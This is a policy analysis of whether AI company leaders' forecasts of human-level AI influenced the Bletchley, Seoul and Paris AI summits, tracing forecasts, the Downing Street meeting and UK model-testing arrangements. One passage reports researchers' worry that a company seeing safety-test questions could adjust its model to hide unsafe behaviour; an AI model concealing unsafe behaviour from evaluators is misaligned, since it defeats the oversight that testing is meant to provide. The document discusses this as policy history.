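# AI company forecasts and the framing of the AI safety summits, from Bletchley to Paris

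## The three summits and what each produced

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies, researchers and campaigners discuss what to do about the most advanced artificial intelligence. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its codebreaking centre during the Second World War. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Over the same period, the heads of several AI companies forecast that AI would match or pass people at most intellectual work, in some cases within a few years. Judging whether those forecasts shaped what governments said at the summits requires knowing what kind of meetings these were, who attended and who chose the guests.

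| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Host | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair |
| Participants | About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Same invitation list as Bletchley, lower attendance | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries |
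| Format | Roundtables on day one, a smaller leaders' session on day two | Leaders by video on day one, ministers in person on day two | Large forum on day one, leaders' plenary on day two, about 100 side events |
| Main documents | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies); Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (about 60 signatories) |

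The British government planned a small summit, limited to around 100 participants, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote on X that the limit meant "very tough choices about invitations", the technology news site DIGIT reported. He expected a rough four-way split between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 organisations from academia and civil society and 40 from industry, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US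 firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

On the first day, the guests discussed types of risk in roundtables, and 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) presented the declaration as a world first. On the second day, leaders and their deputies held a smaller meeting with the main AI developers and some civil society representatives. Several of the countries and companies agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release. Britain also described its new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing such models. The countries present backed a scientific report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit and the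 full version a week before Paris, making the report one of the few things common to all three summits.

The Seoul summit was planned to be smaller than Bletchley. At Bletchley, South Korea had agreed to co-host what the British announcement called a "mini virtual summit" within six months. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a leaders' session held by video under President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, followed by an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. They made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published beforehand, they also asked a few company leaders to join the video session and report on how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley.

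Accounts of Seoul give different numbers of signatories because they count different texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU signed the Ministerial Statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies, and no governments, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are a separate text. The list of ministerial signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* omits China, which took part in person, and Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes only 20 governments and omits eight of the countries that signed the Ministerial Statement.

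France held a larger summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000, including several dozen heads of state, and notes that such numbers made consensus harder but suited a host that wanted to attract investment. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions helped prepare the summit, and more than 800 people had worked in contact groups since the summer of 2024. The programme had five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The Embassy of India in Paris's *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records that President Emmanuel Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace on the evening of 10 February for heads of state and government and the chief executives of major AI companies. The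 leaders' plenary followed the next day.

CSIS counts 61 signatories to the Paris statement, but the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025) lists 60, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

### Who decides what a summit is about

The AI summits began without an organisation behind them, unlike most regular international conferences. A permanent office set up under a UN convention organises the annual climate meetings, for example. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from just before the Paris summit, describes the arrangement as ad hoc. The series has no treaty, secretariat, fixed membership or set procedure for choosing the next host. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and according to the memo, the focus of each summit "has largely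 followed the host country's national priorities".

Velasco and colleagues conclude that the first two summits succeeded. Two of the memo's many contributors worked at Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. The contributors were therefore well placed to describe how the summits worked, but less well placed to judge whether they succeeded.

Bletchley shows how a host can control a summit's agenda. Britain published five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months before the summit. Later that month, it said in its introduction to the event that the summit would focus on the misuse of frontier AI and on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Other international bodies would continue to handle misinformation, bias and mass automation. Critics called for a wider scope weeks before the summit, as Infosecurity Magazine's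 *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Participants did raise those other harms at Bletchley, and the chair's summary discusses them at length, but they raised them at a meeting that Britain had called to discuss frontier AI.

The memo proposed a steadier arrangement, with a small semi-permanent staff, an agenda shared across three successive hosts, and a core track on advanced AI that would include the leading companies, perhaps as observers. Hosts still have most of the freedom they had before. The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and the fifth is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government prepared its plan with India and left the final decision to the Delhi meeting. The Swiss president announced there that Geneva would host in 2027, with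 the United Arab Emirates next in line for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, set the summit's strategic direction and chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It also ruled that sponsors' money must not influence the direction, the official agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

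This design is convenient for anyone who wants to shape a summit. It may be enough to persuade a handful of people around one head of government before they publish the scope, since there is no standing bureaucracy to win over and no need to start with 28 foreign ministries. The gain may not last, though, because the next host can begin again with different advisers and interests.

The host's power is also limited, because it cannot make other governments sign, and in Seoul and Paris the lead host shared the work with a partner. If summits follow the host's national priorities, the AI companies' influence is hard to trace. A host might adopt the same framing as the companies for its own reasons, or the companies' forecasts might have helped form its priorities. The summit's final text would look much the same in both cases.

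### Frontier AI, AGI and timelines

The summits called their subject frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 this mostly meant large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2025. A government can therefore write about frontier AI without taking any view on how capable AI will become or when.

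Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means, loosely, AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Each speaker's own definition matters, because doing most of that work is very different from doing all of it, and matching an average office worker is very different from matching a leading physicist. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The forecasts of most interest here are those of developer leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and senior officers of companies that build frontier AI.

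Timelines can easily mislead. Suppose two chief executives visit the same minister in 2023, and both say "AGI by 2030". The first means there is an even chance that, by the end of that year, some laboratory will have a system that can do most office jobs as well as an ordinary employee, whether or not anyone can buy it. The second is 90 per cent sure that by then businesses everywhere will be using a system that outperforms the best scientists in every field. The minister writes down one date and concludes that the industry agrees. If 2030 ends with a competent artificial office worker in a laboratory and nothing more, the first executive's forecast will have come true, but the second's will not.

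Someone who predicts AGI in 2027 and someone who predicts it in 2035 may also expect the same course of progress but use the term for different points along it. A year means little unless the speaker says what will exist by then, how likely that is, and whether the date refers to a working system or to its widespread use.

Official texts seldom go into such detail. They are more likely to contain urgency language, meaning wording that calls for action soon, with or without a date. A government can endorse such language without accepting any company's timeline, because it may think the models already on sale justify acting soon.

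### From a forecast to a declaration

If company forecasts did influence the summits, they had to go through several stages. First, a leader at an AI developer has to make a forecast. That person, or someone who shares the view, then needs access to the host government while its plans are still open. Officials have to include some of the forecast's content in an official paper, such as a scope note or a discussion paper on risks. Other governments must then accept the declaration line by line. Finally, the executives say whether the outcome was urgent enough for them.

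The chain can break at any of these points, and the step from official paper to declaration looks especially fragile. One government's officials can write a discussion paper as they like, but a declaration needed the agreement of 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley and about 60 signatories in Paris. Wording that the host favors may therefore not make it into the final text.

If an executive warns about AI in spring and a government paper gives a similar warning in autumn, the order proves little about influence, because both may be responses to the same new models, which officials could try for themselves. Companies were also not the only ones warning about advanced AI. The Bletchley guest list included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits that work on its most severe risks and did not need a company to prompt them.

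Better evidence would be a distinctive detail, such as a date, capability threshold or phrase, that came from a company first and appeared later in a government text, ideally after the two had met. Comparing summits with different hosts is another check. If the official framing changes from one summit to the next while the forecasts stay much the same, the forecasts alone cannot explain the change, although they may have influenced one host more than another.

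Executives' reactions are the weakest evidence of influence. A chief executive who praises a summit may have got what he wanted, or may just want to be polite to a government that can regulate him. Public complaints are a little more informative. An executive who says a summit lacked urgency has at least shown that its outcome fell short of what he thinks the timeline requires.

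## What company leaders forecast before Bletchley

In the six months before the Bletchley summit, senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said publicly roughly when they expected very powerful AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes the chatbot Claude.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave his forecast at a Wall Street Journal conference, which Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the company's post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote a second company post, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, submitted *Written Testimony of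 Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee. Soon afterwards he gave Dwarkesh Patel a long podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, appeared on the same podcast in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

| Date in 2023 | Speaker | What would exist | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Hassabis, quoted by Bove | Human-level AI | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | "Could be" |
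| 22 May | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever for OpenAI | AI that beats experts in most fields and produces as much as one of the largest corporations | Within ten years | "Conceivable" |
| 5 July | Leike and Sutskever for OpenAI | Superintelligence, far beyond AGI | This decade | "Could", with "a lot of uncertainty" |
| 25 July | Amodei | AI that can supply the missing steps in a large biological attack | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" |
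| 8 August | Amodei, interviewed by Patel | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years | "Could happen" |
| 26 October | Legg, interviewed by Patel | AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically do | 2028 | 50 per cent |

### Dates for AGI and superintelligence

Of these speakers, only Legg gave a probability of AGI by a given year. The others said that something could happen, which they could have said even if they thought it fairly unlikely.

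In a May 2023 post, OpenAI gave a timeframe of ten years for superintelligence, which runs to 2033. In a July post, it gave "this decade", which ends around 2030. Neither post gives a most likely date, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI had moved its forecast forward by three years in six weeks. In a footnote to the July post, OpenAI explained that it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and had therefore chosen to prepare for superintelligence, the harder case, rather than AGI. The date was closer to a planning assumption than to a prediction, but on the basis of it OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling systems much smarter than people.

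Amodei's August forecast was narrower than the question Patel had asked, which was when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei forecast when someone who talked to a model for an hour would take it for a generally well-educated person. He added that such a model might not be existentially dangerous, and might not take over most AI research or change how the economy works. A model that is better than the average person may not speed up research, because to do that it has to help the best thousand experts. Businesses also need time to fit a new tool into their work. Earlier in the conversation he had said he suspected that all these thresholds would arrive "within a few years", so he expected the larger changes soon but declined to date them. He also made the forecast conditional on neither companies nor governments slowing development for safety reasons.

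Legg gave the most careful definition. He would accept that a machine was an AGI if it passed a very broad set of tests of human thinking, and if people who then deliberately searched for ordinary mental tasks it could not do came back with nothing. His interview appeared six days before the summit, far too late to influence an agenda that Britain had set in September. The forecast itself was old, though. Patel read out a blog post from 2011 in which Legg gave human-level AI a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. The median of a log-normal distribution lies between its mode and its mean, so Legg's even-odds date had hardly moved in twelve years. He traced the belief back to about 2001, well before DeepMind existed. That makes it hard to argue that he invented the date to sell a product or sway a government. (He later kept the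 same odds and the same year for what he had come to call "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.)

### A date for biological misuse

In his written testimony to senators, Amodei sorted AI risks by how soon they would arrive, but gave no date for human-level AI. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as present risks. In the medium term, two to three years away, he expected AI to be good enough at science and engineering that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, above all in biology. He placed loss of control in the long term, without naming a year. At the hearing, he said the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

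The forecast came from Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity specialists. They separated the knowledge a biological attack would require into what anyone can find on Google and what takes expertise, some of which nobody has written down. They then tested whether AI models could supply the second kind. The models of mid-2023 sometimes could, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei told Patel that their tendency to make things up was "the thing that's keeping us safe". Newer models did better than older ones, and he extrapolated from that trend. When Patel pressed him on how sure he was, he said it could be "50-50".

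Outsiders had little means of checking this. Anthropic described its findings only in outline because the details might help an attacker. It offered senators private briefings and had already briefed American officials, who, according to Amodei, found the results disquieting. The secrecy was probably right, but it meant that officials had to go to the company for the evidence, which gave Anthropic access to them that a campaigner with a published report would not have had.

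Patel raised the precedent of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. By 2023 the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous looked laughable. Amodei replied that the announcement had called the decision an experiment, meant to start a habit of caution, and that he now had far more evidence. Both points are reasonable, but the episode shows that people at the leading companies could worry too early, and that the public tends to remember such warnings without their caveats.

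### Why they expected progress to continue

The forecasts relied heavily on scaling, the observation that language models improve steadily as developers train larger ones on more data with more computing power. Developers train these models to predict the next word in a text. Amodei told Patel that the models' error falls so smoothly as they grow that researchers can sometimes predict it to several significant figures, but that nobody really knew why.

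Amodei told the Senate that he made a rough estimate of an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these figures imply growth by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or about 30 to 8,000 over the two to three years of his biology forecast.

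Even the low figure is enormous, which explains why people who believed the formula expected a lot to change by 2026. But the formula measures what goes into a model. Using it to forecast what the model will do means assuming that a smaller prediction error brings new abilities, and that those abilities arrive on schedule. Amodei himself thought specific abilities were "very hard to predict". He compared the problem to predicting the weather on a particular day, which can't be done even though the averages are predictable. Models had picked up arithmetic and coding quite suddenly.

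This is a problem for the biology forecast, because helping with an attack is a specific ability. Amodei answered that people can find early signs of an ability if they look closely enough. Before models could add, the probability they gave to the correct answer had already risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. He thought Anthropic was seeing the same early signs in biology. If he was right, those signs were good evidence that the ability was coming, but much weaker evidence that it would take two to three years rather than five.

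The argument also assumed that the inputs would keep growing. Amodei listed the ways this might fail. Developers could run out of training text or computing power. The design of the models could turn out to be wrong, or training them to predict the next word could reward the wrong things. He considered all of these unlikely. He acknowledged that each increase in computing power had begun to reduce the loss by less than before, but he thought the last small gains might matter most. He expected companies to spend about a hundred times more on their largest models.

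Legg reasoned in a similar way but relied less on scale alone. He told Patel that computing power and data had been growing exponentially, which made any algorithm that could use more of both increasingly valuable and attracted more investment. He had calculated that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. But he thought the models of 2023 lacked humanlike memory for recent events, and that fixing this would require a design change. He also thought models would need to search through possibilities to be truly creative. His 2028 date therefore depended on researchers solving several open problems in about five years. He saw no big obstacles, and when Patel asked what the most likely reason would be if AGI had not arrived by 2029, he said he didn't know.

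### A warning with no date

The best-known statement of the period, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, contains no forecast. Its single 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no timeline, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it does not specify what the dangers are, how to reduce them or who should do it.

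Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories, none of them from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

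The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its May *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people, including Bengio, who signed both, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Altman criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). The heads of three competing companies could agree on the one-sentence statement partly because it did not commit them to stopping or to meeting any deadline.

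At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had second thoughts within days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He expected people to see new security risks long before they arrived, because somewhat less dangerous machines would appear first, and he found this reassuring. Amodei made a similar point about early signs but believed they had already appeared.

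### Disagreement inside the industry and among researchers

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the most prominent dissenter at a company that built large models. In Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). He compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He said that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if a design looked unsafe, people could simply not build it.

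In September, LeCun (2023) gave the Senate a more measured version in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*. He acknowledged that language models had surprised everyone in the field, including him. But he said that they reasoned poorly and that their fluency made them look more intelligent than they were. He added that no robot could clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which a child learns easily.

LeCun differed from the other companies' leaders more in tone than in timeline. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, and Digital Trends reported that he thought this was "years if not decades" away. The near end of that range overlaps with Hassabis's "maybe within a decade". In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told senators that all three Turing winners, including LeCun, had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels.

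They disagreed much more about whether people would notice danger in time and be able to act on it. LeCun's off switch works if developers recognise an unsafe system and everyone who has one chooses to turn it off. Amodei doubted both conditions. He told the Senate that developers could not easily learn everything a model was capable of without releasing it widely, and that bad actors might build, steal or adapt a model of their own. Each man's view also suited his employer. Meta gave some of its models away, and LeCun argued that openness would make AI safer. Amodei, whose company Anthropic kept its models closed, counted powerful open models among the ways dangerous abilities could spread. That does not make either view wrong, but a government hearing from both men had reason to look for evidence from other sources.

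In April 2023, Stanford University published figures from a poll of computer scientists and AI researchers. Bove reported that 58 per cent considered AGI an "important concern" and 36 per cent thought it could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Worry about AI therefore extended well beyond the three companies, but the results did not confirm the companies' timelines, because a researcher could hold either opinion while expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2080. Bove summed up expert opinion on when AGI would arrive as a few years to a few decades, if it was possible at all.

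In a June poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale conference, 34 per cent said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and another 8 per cent said within five, Taylor reported, while 58 per cent said it could never happen. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Though poor evidence about AI itself, their answers show fairly well how far talk of short timelines had spread by that summer.

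### What a government could do with the forecasts

A government that is given a date for AGI has a reason to hurry, but it still has to work out what to do. The company leaders meant different things by human-level AI, most gave no probabilities, and no official test could show whether AGI was getting closer. An undated warning, such as the extinction statement, can make an issue a higher priority, but a ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend or what to have ready by when.

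OpenAI tied its proposals to thresholds, so a government could start on them without deciding whether superintelligence would come in 2030 or 2060. In the May post, published two days before Altman met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, OpenAI suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. The authority would inspect and audit any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and weaker systems would not face that kind of regulation.

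Amodei's biology forecast was the most practical, because it named a danger that officials could test for and a period short enough to plan for. Amodei asked for safety tests during training and before release, with priority given to national security threats, and for money to improve the tests, which he thought were far behind those for cars and aircraft. He also wanted tighter security for advanced chips and AI models. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. If the forecast proved wrong, a government that had followed this advice would still have a working testing programme, and officials would know from the tests that the danger had not arrived. He considered long-term risks too abstract for policymakers to address directly, and recommended working on nearer ones as practice.

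Amodei's forecast of two to three years would also be easy to recognise in a government paper. A warning about biological misuse without that timeframe would be much harder to trace to him, because Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND Corporation, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023, four months before Amodei did.

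## How the forecasts reached the British government

Between late March and early June 2023, the British government came to see the largest AI models as a more urgent issue. On 29 March it set out its policy plans in a white paper, which left AI to existing regulators such as those for medicines and data protection. Ministers acknowledged that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might need more thought. But they considered it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them because rules might stifle innovation and slow adoption, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ten weeks later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI.

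The change affected diplomacy and spending more than law. Sunak never introduced rules for foundation models, and days before Bletchley he was still saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The change was clearer in how the government described its spending. Soon after the white paper, it gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce to build Britain's own capabilities and spread the use of "safe and reliable" models. By June, Sunak was describing the same £100 million as spending on AI safety, and saying that no other government spent as much.

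### The meeting in Downing Street

On 24 May Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at 10 Downing Street. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed what the companies might do voluntarily and how countries could work together. Sunak said Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion, and the chief executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce.

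The public statement contains no forecast and refers only to "fast-moving advances" and the speed of innovation. Hassabis and Altman had both given timelines in public that month, but the statement does not show whether either man repeated his to Sunak.

Accounts differ on who raised the risks. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that the group first talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to the summit. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico report, give the executives a more active part, writing that the three men discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain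 could lead an international summit on governing AI.

TIME's account has a problem with dates. The declaration it describes matches the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which appeared on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The March letter calling for a pause does not fit, because Altman had criticised it. The account could still be right if all three men had signed the extinction statement by 24 May and someone had told Sunak, which is quite possible. The center published the statement with hundreds of names, which it must have collected beforehand, and a signatory or an adviser could have shown Downing Street a copy. Otherwise, TIME's sources, looking back after more than a year, may have confused the meeting with something Sunak read or said the following week. Minutes of the meeting or a dated list of signatures would settle the matter.

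The two versions are easier to reconcile on who said what. Sunak may have raised the risks, and the executives may then have told him that the risks were grave and that Britain was a good place to discuss them. He could have invited them to a summit in the same conversation in which they argued for one. TIME describes a summit already planned for November, but this may be hindsight, since two weeks later the government promised one only for "this autumn".

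If TIME is right, Sunak was already worried when the executives arrived. Their public warning had reached him before the meeting, so they may still have influenced him. He wanted to know why they had signed it, though they may have expected to spend the meeting on investment.

### From the meeting to the summit

Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, to discuss an international agency to police AI. According to the Daily Mail's *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI*, Sunak already considered the March white paper out of date, and his own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit. The executives were not alone in asking for one. In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, though on the ethical use of AI, as Ritchie and colleagues point out.

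The idea of an international agency is more likely to have come from a company. OpenAI proposed an international inspection authority on 22 May. Four days later Sunak was discussing an agency with Pichai, and by 12 June he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The timing suggests a connection, but Sunak's plans only loosely matched OpenAI's proposal. He included no such inspections in the summit announcement or his June speech, and instead compared the summit to the annual climate conferences.

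Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) justified it partly by citing the "dozens of leading experts" who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity. It also mentioned the Downing Street meeting and a G7 discussion in Hiroshima. Other reasons had little to do with danger. The British AI industry contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and officials said leaving the EU allowed Britain to act faster. The government quoted five company executives, including Hassabis and Amodei, but no academics or campaigners. Palantir, an American data company, announced the same day that it would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development.

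Five days later Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about threats to values and freedoms and about "the most extreme risks of all". He concluded that a country wanting to lead on AI also had to lead on safety. But he spent more of the speech on investment, skills and public services, and said that growth was one of his five priorities.

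Someone asked Sunak that day whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He started with jobs and misuse, then described "capability overhang", where a system can do things its creators did not foresee. He attributed the gravest worries to others, saying that "some would call" the risks existential and others would compare them to pandemics or nuclear war. Sunak was relying on expert warnings, not making his own forecast, and he did not say which experts he meant. Hassabis was speaking alongside him, as Hughes (2023) reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. "Pioneers" could describe Hassabis, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio at least as well.

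### What the companies had promised

In his London speech, Sunak also announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. According to TIME, the three chief executives had agreed to this at the May meeting. The joint statement contains only their more general promise to work with the taskforce.

A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share, as The Next Web noted in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). TIME reports that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the phrase meant. It could have meant access to the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which would have let the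 government run the models on its own computers and examine them closely. It could also have meant a link to models on the companies' own computers, in which case the companies might have been able to watch the government's tests.

The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would ask for the same. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and admitted privately that it had been a mistake. They preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

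The risk of companies watching the tests was harder to deal with. Some researchers worried that a company that could see the questions might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Testers could ask for detailed help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that could help with the harmless virus could probably help with the dangerous one too.

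Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave MPs a simpler account on 8 November, a week after Bletchley. He said the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage" because testers needed only the kind of access the public would have, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). This fits TIME's account if he was describing the position after officials had backed down, but he did not mention the earlier request. The detailed agreements with the three companies were still being negotiated, five months after Sunak announced the promise. Nine companies had joined a wider testing agreement at Bletchley, and Clifford acknowledged that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

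The promise did lead to tests. By January 2025 the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME. But the government had to negotiate with the companies because Sunak had chosen voluntary testing over legislation, so his officials could examine an unreleased model only if its maker let them.

### Advisers with ties to the companies

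The companies also had less formal ways to reach the government. Hughes describes Hassabis, one of the forecasters, as a government adviser on AI. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to a profile in TIME.

Shortly before Bletchley, the British campaign group The Citizens said in a report on these connections that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". Hassabis and another DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, had run a research team at OpenAI until 2021. Google had given $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal.

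The group also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose funders have spent heavily on research into extreme AI risks. Christiano was a prominent supporter. David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce, had received more than $2 million from funders linked to the movement. The Citizens argued that the influence of the movement and the technology companies explained why the summit would focus on a distant catastrophe instead of harms that AI was already causing.

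Most of these people arrived too late to influence Britain's decision to call a summit. The important exception is Clifford, who was working on the taskforce while the government was changing its mind. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took over the taskforce in June and then built the advisory board that Bengio joined. The advisers could still influence what the summit discussed.

A financial tie is also weak evidence of what an adviser wanted. Bengio's institute took Google's money, yet he signed the March letter calling for a pause that would have applied to Google. Hogarth had warned against a rush to artificial general intelligence and written that "We are not powerless to slow down this race". People who shared the companies' view of the danger could therefore want policies that the companies did not. The Citizens treated effective altruism and the technology companies as a combined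 influence, which makes such disagreements hard to see.

Clifford told MPs that he disagreed with commentators who saw the summit as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He pointed out that the government was asking very large companies, rather than small ones, to submit their models for testing. This is a good answer to the charge that the big developers wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals, but a weaker one to the charge that they had helped choose the summit's subject.

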